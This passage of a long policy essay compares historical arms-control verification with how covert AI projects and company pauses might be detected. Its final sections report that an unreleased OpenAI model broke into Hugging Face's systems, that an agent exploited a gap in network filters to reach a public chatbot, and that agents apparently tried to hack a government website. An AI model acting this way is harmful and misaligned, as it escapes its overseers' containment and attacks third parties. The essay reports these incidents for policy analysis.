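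Some evidence seemed to support their fears. Germany had not stopped nuclear research, and Reed counts some 20 experimental reactors there by the end of the war. In September 1944 American investigators learned that German companies had taken more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium from Belgium since 1940. Before the war, the companies had bought less than a ton a month. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the investigators then searched for the rest of the Belgian stock, sometimes within 200 yards of the German lines.

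Britain may have had better evidence much earlier. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says an informant at a Norwegian plant reported in 1942 that its heavy water, a material for reactors, was going to only two addresses. That suggested small experiments, but the British didn't tell the Americans. The British spy Paul Rosbaud may also have reported the German decision itself, although *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the published account of this "thinly documented".

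The Americans changed their minds in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies, captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. The most useful were ordinary letters and gossip between colleagues, which showed that as late as that August the Germans had only recently begun their reactor work and had not separated a useful amount of the uranium needed for a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

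Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, used this knowledge to advise General Eisenhower's chief of staff, who had asked whether the Allies should attack faster and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush replied that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them.

General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, was more cautious. In April 1945, after his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, he wrote that as long as the ore was hidden "we could not be sure" that Germany wasn't preparing to use atomic weapons. The letters had shown what German scientists were doing, but Groves also wanted control of the material.

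After the war the Americans made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet program. They thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Houghton blames a fragmented intelligence effort, whose analysts had so little information from the Soviet Union that they often relied on American and German experience. In both cases, weak evidence allowed the Americans to misjudge the threat from a rival.

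### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on a similar rocket that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". A year after the test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leadership had chosen not to deploy many of its first model, which Americans called the SS-6. It was huge, took many hours to prepare for launch and was an easy target.

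American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found almost no deployed missiles. Air Force officers argued that the missiles were in the areas the planes hadn't covered. But if the Soviets had spread a large force around the country, the planes would probably have photographed some of it. If the planes had covered 30% of the suitable places and the Soviets had put missiles at ten of them without regard to the flights, the chance of missing all ten would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. However, the Soviets tracked the flights by radar and could have chosen their sites accordingly, so nobody could rule out the Air Force's argument until the photographs covered much more ground.

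With so little direct evidence, analysts had to guess what a sensible Soviet planner would do. According to an intelligence annex published by the CIA (1961), the missile estimates depended heavily on indirect evidence and on Soviet military thinking. In 1960 the Army and Navy forecast 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to CIA briefing notes. The Air Force had the most to gain from a high number because it operated America's own long-range missiles.

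In September 1961, evidence from new satellites led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The State Department reprinted that estimate as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It also published a later estimate that put the SS-6 force at only four launchers, all at one complex.

The public believed in the missile gap for longer than some officials did. By 1960 President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt it, but he would have had to reveal the U-2 flights to explain why. A government that learns from secret sources that a rival is holding back may be unable to convince its own legislature, let alone its allies.

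Soviet restraint also proved temporary. The later estimate projected 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, most for a newer missile. In May 1961 the CIA had predicted 200 to 400 for the same date, so its long-range forecast was reasonable even though American estimates of the existing force had been far too high. The Soviet Union had hardly any missiles in 1960, but that did not mean it had given up on them.

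### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq and South Africa both secretly destroyed weapons at the start of the 1990s. Outsiders came to believe South Africa's account within about two years, but many governments still did not believe Iraq's in 2003.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq deceived International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors by pursuing nuclear weapons in buildings next to those they were inspecting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the program as nearly successful and says its discovery depended on Iraq's defeat in the war.

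In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons and destroy them under supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons and kept few usable records. Until 1995 it also denied having made biological weapons. That August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan and told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, which was broadly true. But Iraq responded to his defection by handing over a huge cache of hidden documents. These proved that it had been lying for years, which shaped foreign opinion more than Kamel's reassurance did.

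UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In under four months they carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. But they could not confirm, for example, that Iraq had destroyed all 8,500 liters of anthrax it admitted making. The American government treated such gaps as signs of hidden weapons and invaded in March 2003. An American-led search team later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks and ended its nuclear program in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous, so he, like Khrushchev, had a reason to appear better armed than he was.

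South Africa built six atomic bombs and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in early 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He did not publicly admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993, after officials had dismantled them and shredded the design documents. Iraq also destroyed weapons and documents before disclosing them.

South Africa had kept the operating records of the plant that enriched its uranium. De Klerk also let IAEA inspectors visit sites they had not known about and question people who had worked on the bombs. The inspectors used the records to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant should have produced, then compared the result with the amount in storage. They found discrepancies and spent many months working through them. They also watched workers disable two test shafts that satellites had spotted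 in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. By late 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that South Africa had kept any part of a weapon.

South Africa's production records were convincing because inspectors could check them against the uranium in storage and the waste the plant had left behind. Inspectors had no comparable check on Iraq's anthrax, because soil samples might show that anthrax had been dumped at a site but could not reliably show how much. South Africa also wanted better relations with the rest of the world and no longer had an enemy it hoped to frighten with its bombs.

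### Biopreparat and a false halt

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned the development and production of biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. Over the next two years the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making vaccines and drugs. It made some, but it also ran laboratories and factories for weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

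Outsiders got a strong clue about the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's factories, but a tank for growing vaccine bacteria looks much like one for growing anthrax.

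In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. American and British experts visited several of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts continued to deny any weapons work. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued after the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia has never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors, so it is much less certain that this program ended than that South Africa's did.

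A defector is much more useful for exposing a false halt than for proving a real one. Pasechnik said that the Soviet Union was still doing forbidden work, and experts could visit the places he named. Kamel said that Iraq's weapons no longer existed, which nobody could confirm by visiting a place.

### German arms companies abroad

Biopreparat's civilian status helped to hide a state program, and real private companies have also helped to hide such programs. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines, tanks or military aircraft, and Allied inspectors worked inside the country until 1927. In 1922 three German shipbuilders, including one owned by Krupp, set up a design office in The Hague with secret support from the German navy. The office designed submarines for foreign customers, including Turkey and Finland, and German engineers and naval officers gained experience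 by testing them. The aircraft maker Junkers opened a factory near Moscow.

The Dutch office looked to most observers like an ordinary exporter with genuine customers, and the Allied inspectors had no right to search it. Germany put its first new submarine into service in June 1935, 11 days after signing an agreement with Britain that allowed it to have submarines. The design drew on a boat the Dutch office had produced for Finland.

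But commercial problems exposed parts of the scheme. After falling out with the army over money, Junkers circulated an account of their dealings among German politicians, and the Manchester Guardian reported on the Russian factory in December 1926. The next year, a film company that had received money from a secret naval fund collapsed, and a Berlin newspaper investigated. The same fund had supported the submarine office. The navy couldn't fully control these companies' creditors and disputes, but submarine development continued despite the scandals.

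### What inspection systems have caught

Baker reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop countries from acquiring weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection or monitoring system has no known major failure. The international sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests, for instance, detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

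Weaker inspection systems did fail. The IAEA's basic inspection agreements concentrate on sites that governments declare. As far as Baker can tell, no country has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site they cover. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites elsewhere, and the basic agreements did not enable the IAEA to detect them. Some negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA began adding agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors request access to almost any location.

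The good record of the strongest systems is less conclusive than it sounds, because few countries are known to have tried to cheat them. If there had been three serious attempts, a system with only a 50% chance of catching each would still have had a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The small number of known attempts may mean that the systems deter cheating or, as Baker acknowledges, that some cheating remains undiscovered.

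Even the strongest IAEA system is much better at checking known sites than at finding secret ones. It aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites. Baker finds no comparable process for undeclared sites and concludes that the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Inspections are still needed to confirm what intelligence agencies report, because other countries may not trust a rival's secret evidence.

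### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapons-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both elements are relatively rare and give off radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, whereas nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it happens. This gap matters most for agreements about what a model can do. To check a promise to stop large training runs, inspectors could at least count chips and measure electricity use.

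Baker is cautiously optimistic for that reason, but only about training that needs large numbers of specialized chips, and only if governments prepare ways to inspect the chips without exposing secrets. Algorithms and data are much harder to track because inspectors have little to count.

The South African method would also fail for a finished model, because a model can be copied. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one portable drive. Its owner could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. South Africa could not copy its uranium, so when inspectors accounted for what the plant had made, they had good evidence that there was no second stock.

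Biological weapons are in some ways a closer comparison to AI. A small sample of bacteria can produce a new stock, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, much as the same chips can train a model or serve customers. The precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union hid its program for a long time in an organization whose buildings outsiders could see.

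## How large a secret AI project could be

Biological weapons are easy to hide partly because they take up so little space. A frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which is the basis of an argument that it is too large to hide. The argument has three premises:

1. Frontier AI needs a vast amount of compute.
2. Outsiders can trace that much compute.
3. They will find it soon enough for rivals to respond.

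All three are plausible for a secret project that tries to match the largest companies, but less plausible for a smaller project that breaks an agreement without catching up with anyone.

### How much compute a violation needs

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in several proposed agreements. Four would ban training above a set size, which is 10²⁴ operations in the strictest, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit if every H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples.

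| Limit on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Outsiders are least likely to find the smallest of these sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly ten megawatts, even if nobody is trying to hide the site. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The figure of 10,000 comes from a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish a firm threshold, and the paper acknowledges that it relies on a single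 study. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding small sites than this program was.

A strict limit is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would break a limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days, but would take eight years to break a limit of 10²⁷, by which time someone would probably have revealed the site.

### What smuggling shows about tracing chips

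Tracing compute may be feasible because few companies can make advanced chips or the parts and equipment they require. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If these companies' governments cooperated, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a known data center.

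Chips that buyers already own are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* could not match 4.5 million of them to particular companies. It attributes 1.1 million of these to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known.

American export controls have tested how well governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the rules. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That many chips would have provided about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. These figures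 are extrapolated from known cases using a model and are not a count of confirmed smuggling.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. Part of Epoch AI's method follows the think tank's, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

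Epoch AI began with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion or disappearance of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting Nvidia hardware worth $2.5 billion through a front company.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

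The courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China.

Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling comes to light. It chose a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Given 282,000 known H100-equivalents, the total would be about 350,000 if 80% comes to light and 2.8 million if 10% does. Epoch AI's final range is narrower because it also allows for false allegations and uses evidence from sellers inside China, but the result still depends heavily on the guess about detection.

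Public records have revealed far less than prosecutors and reporters have. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, traced three supply routes using Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In the second, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third was Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and has owners who may have ties to China.

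Kondi thinks these findings almost certainly understate the real volume. The Supermicro case supports this, since the university purchases and the 50 shipments total about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in that case.

Smuggling on this scale shows that a great many chips can leave the legal market without anyone stopping them. It is weaker evidence that one secret project could gather and keep them. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, and selling them isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertised openly. The CNAS report found 132 listings on Chinese marketplaces. Enforcement was also poor. According to the report, smugglers in just three known cases probably made more than twice what the responsible American agency spends on enforcing export controls in a year. If both governments wanted an agreement to work, they could put far more effort into tracking chips.

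*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, so information from the suppliers of those components could help reveal hidden sites. But new controls would not locate chips that smugglers had already delivered to China, so other countries would have to find those chips or trust China to declare them.

### Whether the evidence arrives in time

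According to the Supermicro indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. That is nearly 30,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion, three times the size at which a site becomes fairly easy to spot. American officials blocked further shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. A rival government may therefore learn of a diversion well before anyone else, but still only after the chips have arrived.

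Some evidence appears only when a project publishes its work. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) examined the published parameters of models from four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. A finished model retains traces of the random numbers that training starts from. In six models released since April, these traces matched the way Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips generate random numbers. The match is evidence, but not proof, that the developers also trained the models on Blackwell chips. This method can catch smuggling after the fact, but it would reveal nothing about a secret project that did not release its models.

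How much a delay in detection matters depends on what the project is trying to do. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could train the trillion-parameter model described earlier in 17 days, so evidence that took months to arrive would come too late to prevent the training. If a project needed ten years to reach its goal, its rivals would have that long to notice it. The best-developed public estimates of a secret project's chances depend heavily on this second case.

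### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is a long, detailed scenario about the future of AI by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at everything. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* calls the deal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

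A supplement to the scenario estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that China runs the diversion competently, the United States enforces Plan A's policies competently, and the Americans get no unambiguous evidence of a violation. They might still get ambiguous evidence, like the evidence that divided McNamara and McCone in 1963.

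One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the time. About half of the world's compute is used for AI research and development, so the project has about 0.5% as much compute as everyone else's AI research combined.

The project would be large in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had only about 2.4 times as much computing capacity at the end of 2025. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the project's computing equipment would draw about 420 megawatts. If chips keep becoming 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, the same capacity would draw between 100 and 170 megawatts after two or three years.

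*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open questions about the scenario, predicts that a secret project would be slow, on the view that progress depends mainly on compute. Its best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A developer with less compute trains models more slowly and runs fewer experiments, so it also finds better algorithms more slowly. The slowdown is less than tenfold because research also depends on labor, and because the developer keeps the models it already has.

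If the same relationship holds for other differences in compute, a developer with 1/k as much compute takes k^0.78 times as long, since 10^0.78 is about 6. The table applies this formula to the range in the supplement. We also assume that a leading developer has 15 million H100-equivalents for research, roughly what each of six or seven companies would have if they split the world's research compute equally, and that a rival has a 20% chance each year of discovering the secret project.

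| Secret project (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute | Years to make one year of a leading developer's progress | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 29 | 0.2% |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 4% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6 | 26% |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.7 | 44% |

The 14 years in the second row are close to what the scenario seems to imply. In the scenario, the deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before a race would produce superintelligence, and the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The AI Futures Project gives the covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough.

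But the project in the scenario is smaller than the supplement's median estimate, which was reportedly about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance that the United States would later find the project. In the table, tripling the project's size cuts the time it needs by more than half and raises its chance of staying hidden from 4% to 26%. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a larger project would also be easier to find. Still, the 10% figure doesn't necessarily hold for every project within the authors' range.

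Several of the inputs are matters of judgment:

- **The world's compute.** The figure of 200 million H100-equivalents is the easiest to defend. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies about 22 million at the end of 2025, so the total would have to roughly double each year. Sales of AI computing power, as Epoch AI measures them, have been growing faster than that.
- **The share that China could divert.** No government has yet enforced anything like Plan A, so the 0.1% to 1.4% can't come from experience. Smugglers' 3% of the world total by 2025 is more than twice the top of the range, but they had several years and faced weak enforcement.
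- **The effect of having less compute.** The group based part of its model on a poll of AI researchers. Larsen says that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are currently improving. With the group's range of 3.5 to 8 times, the 14 years in the table could be anything from 6 to 22.
- **The chance of discovery.** The authors think that the United States would very likely find a project of this size even without new technology, but they are less sure of this. By 2040 they expect lie detectors and better methods of verification to settle the matter.

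Larsen writes that members of the team "had different intuitions" about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain. The numbers are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but they are too uncertain to settle whether a government should accept a deal.

### Better algorithms and later starts

A secret project would need less compute if algorithms improved. Researchers measure this saving as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of two means that a new algorithm gets the same result with half the compute. Amodei, quoted by Epoch AI, has said that every frontier company regularly discovers such improvements, often with a gain of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10.

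These gains multiply. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that algorithms now become perhaps ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, an AI system that takes three months to train on 100,000 H100s today would take three months on 1,000 H100s two years from now. The project would then need only a site that looks like part of a hotel, rather than one that satellites can usually find.

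In a race, better algorithms would help a small project less than they seem to, because its larger rivals would use the same improvements to move further ahead. During a halt, the frontier stays where it is, so a hidden project that keeps improving its algorithms can eventually reach and pass it. A halt that stopped large training runs but allowed algorithm research would therefore become less safe every year.

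Plan A tries to deal with this by letting permitted projects advance mainly through more compute, while restricting research on algorithms. The plan makes AI research public, so a secret project could copy a new algorithm but would still lack the chips. The approach works best if important algorithms take large amounts of compute to discover or to benefit from. Epoch AI has published experiments on this hypothesis, using a version of the old language model GPT-2 with only 165 million parameters. The results would need confirmation at the scale of today's models.

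Another drawback of Plan A is that adding compute while holding back research leaves the permitted projects with a huge stock of chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could use those chips for unrestricted research almost at once. Larsen attributes this criticism to Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder". As one alternative, Larsen suggests limiting compute more and algorithms less, which would be easier to enforce.

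The deal's start date matters at least as much as these choices. The scenario presents a start one year before AI can fully automate programming as fairly acceptable, and an earlier start as preferable. It treats covert projects as much more worrying if the deal starts afterwards, when AI is already rapidly improving itself. A project that progresses at one fourteenth of normal speed needs 14 years if it starts a year of normal progress from its goal, but only 14 months if it starts a month away. If the chance of discovery is 20% each year, the project has a 4% chance of staying hidden for the 14 years and a 77% chance of staying hidden for the 14 months.

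### Why a government might try anyway

The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project, with less than a 10% chance of success, would not be worth attempting. A reader commenting on the group's blog disagrees, arguing that agreeing to Plan A while continuing in secret would benefit China whatever happened to the project, because the deal would slow the United States down.

Slowing a rival has value, as the reader says, but China would gain that benefit by signing the deal, whether or not it cheated, and could lose it if the Americans discovered a secret project and left the deal. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a rival's motives for signing than to expect it to cheat. A secret project could still make signing more attractive to a government that feared the other side was cheating, because it would offer some insurance.

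A low chance of success doesn't rule out cheating either. Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of success, a 60% chance of discovery, and otherwise fails undetected. Ignoring the cost of the project, cheating is worthwhile if the gain from success is more than six times the loss from discovery. A government that expected superintelligence to decide which country dominated the world might think the gain was far larger than that, unless discovery would lead to something as serious as war.

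## Release schedules and the meaning of a company's silence

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for recent work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a fission bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

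Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States, where physicists were withholding their fission papers. He was largely wrong about Germany, whose army had recently cut back its uranium work. Physicists in all three countries were publishing little or nothing on fission, so he could not have told from the journals which country had cut back.

The Kremlin had evidence besides Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence sources reported large British and American efforts. According to a summary published with a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, Stalin began a small program in late 1942 or early 1943 because of scientists' urging and intelligence reports. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says the intelligence also described Germany as very active,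 so it did not correct Flyorov's mistake.

Flyorov had one advantage over someone watching an AI company today. Many independent scientists in several countries had stopped publishing on an exciting new subject at about the same time, which failed experiments could hardly explain. The war could partly explain it, since many physicists had moved to other work, such as radar. When a single company stops releasing models, there are more ordinary explanations.

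### What a gap in releases could mean

A company goes dark when it stops publishing or releasing, whether or not its work continues. The table lists five possible reasons for this and the other traces that should accompany each.

| Reason for the gap | What else should change | What should stay much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint: the company has stopped training stronger models | Staff move to other work, and chips go to customers or back to the cloud provider | Existing products |
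| Secrecy: the company is hiding continued work | Research papers and conference talks stop too | Hiring, electricity use and compute spending |
| Technical failure: new models disappoint | Senior researchers leave, and small updates to old models replace new ones | Compute spending, which may even rise |
| Shortage of compute | Usage limits tighten, prices rise, and the company pays more for short-term capacity | Research hiring and papers |
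| Internal use: the company keeps its best model for its own research | Software and research results appear faster than the released models could explain | Compute spending, even if sales growth slows |

Restraint and secrecy are hard to tell apart, because either can leave a company with busy data centers and no new release. A company that has stopped developing new models gains by letting someone check, unlike one that is hiding its work. But refusing an inspection is weak evidence of secret development, since an honest company also has trade secrets to protect.

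A short gap between releases means very little. Suppose a company releases a model every two months on average. If the releases come at random, a gap of six months or more will follow about 5% of them (e⁻³) even when nothing has changed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, 20 have chosen restraint, 80 have one of the other four reasons, and nothing has changed at the remaining 900. If all of the 20 and half of the 80 go silent for six months, there will be 105 silent companies, including 45 that are silent by chance. The probability that a silent company has chosen restraint is then 19%, up from 2% before the silence. Even 19% is generous, because it assumes that restraint always stops releases. A company could end its large training runs and keep releasing improved versions of its existing models.

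### Models that companies keep to themselves

A steady flow of releases can mislead outsiders too, because companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was unreleased, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes, and outsiders learned what it could do because of that attack.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch covered them in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Someone who judged OpenAI only by the products on sale that week would have underestimated its mathematical ability. OpenAI could have kept the results private along with the model.

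Anthropic revealed a similar gap in December, when it published a chart that includes three models labeled "internal", dated August, September and November 2026. None of them was on sale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

The gap is not always large. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a heavily redacted study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress inside Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One chart showed unnamed Anthropic models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and guessed that they were other versions of those models. The scores in each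 pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the rate of 29 points a year on METR's chart. The pairing is an outsider's guess based on matching dates, but it suggests that the gap varies a great deal from model to model.

Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else before releasing it. A company that follows this plan releases nothing whether it is still working or has stopped, so its silence isn't evidence of either. Outsiders have to rely on other traces, such as fundraising, cloud contracts and staff moves. A secret state program has no release schedule either, and it usually doesn't raise money from investors.

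### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

The pauses of 2026 are the nearest thing to a test of what outsiders can learn when a leading company says it has stopped.

| Pause | What the company reportedly stopped | What continued | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date; some internal use of models with tools | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, products | The attack on Hugging Face, and that products still worked |
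| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | One training run for good, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the public API, perhaps research with weaker models | Some related incidents, and that products still worked |
| Anthropic, reported in late September | "Non-essential" training | Products and the development of new internal models | Almost nothing about the pause itself |

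Condon dates the start of OpenAI's first pause to July. OpenAI described the pause on August 18, giving its length but not its dates. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately, giving priority to safety research. The statement does not mention a pause in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), so pretraining may have continued.

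The second pause began when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run on September 20 and has said it will not restart it. IANS quotes the company as saying it "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, which it announced on September 25.

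Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, which was 11 days after the incident, though the wider pause may have lasted only six days. The article appeared on October 24, more than three weeks after training resumed.

Neither pause left an obvious gap in OpenAI's releases. GPT-6 Astra came out within weeks of the first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra within seven weeks of the second. The 722 manuscripts that appeared five days after the restart don't show that OpenAI violated the pause, because the model could have written them before September 20 and the pause did not cover inference without tools.

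Outsiders had independent evidence of some of the behavior that worried OpenAI. Condon reports that Transluce, an AI evaluator, found agents apparently from OpenAI trying to hack a Department of Education website, and that two federal agencies commented on the incidents. Nobody outside OpenAI has published comparable evidence that the training stopped. OpenAI's cloud providers may have seen a change in how it used their chips, but they didn't report one.

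Future pauses could be even harder to notice. OpenAI expects to pause again, and under its new rules staff must stop a training run if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A stop of a few hours would not show up in any release schedule or quarterly account.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. 北京商报 reports that by the end of September the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the setup of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper cites no company statement and doesn't explain what counted as non-essential or whether the pause affected pretraining. Anthropic's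 own chart shows a new internal model in September and a much stronger one in November, so any pause did not stop the company from developing better models.

### Publishing a model's loss without the model

A company can report its internal progress without releasing a model. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

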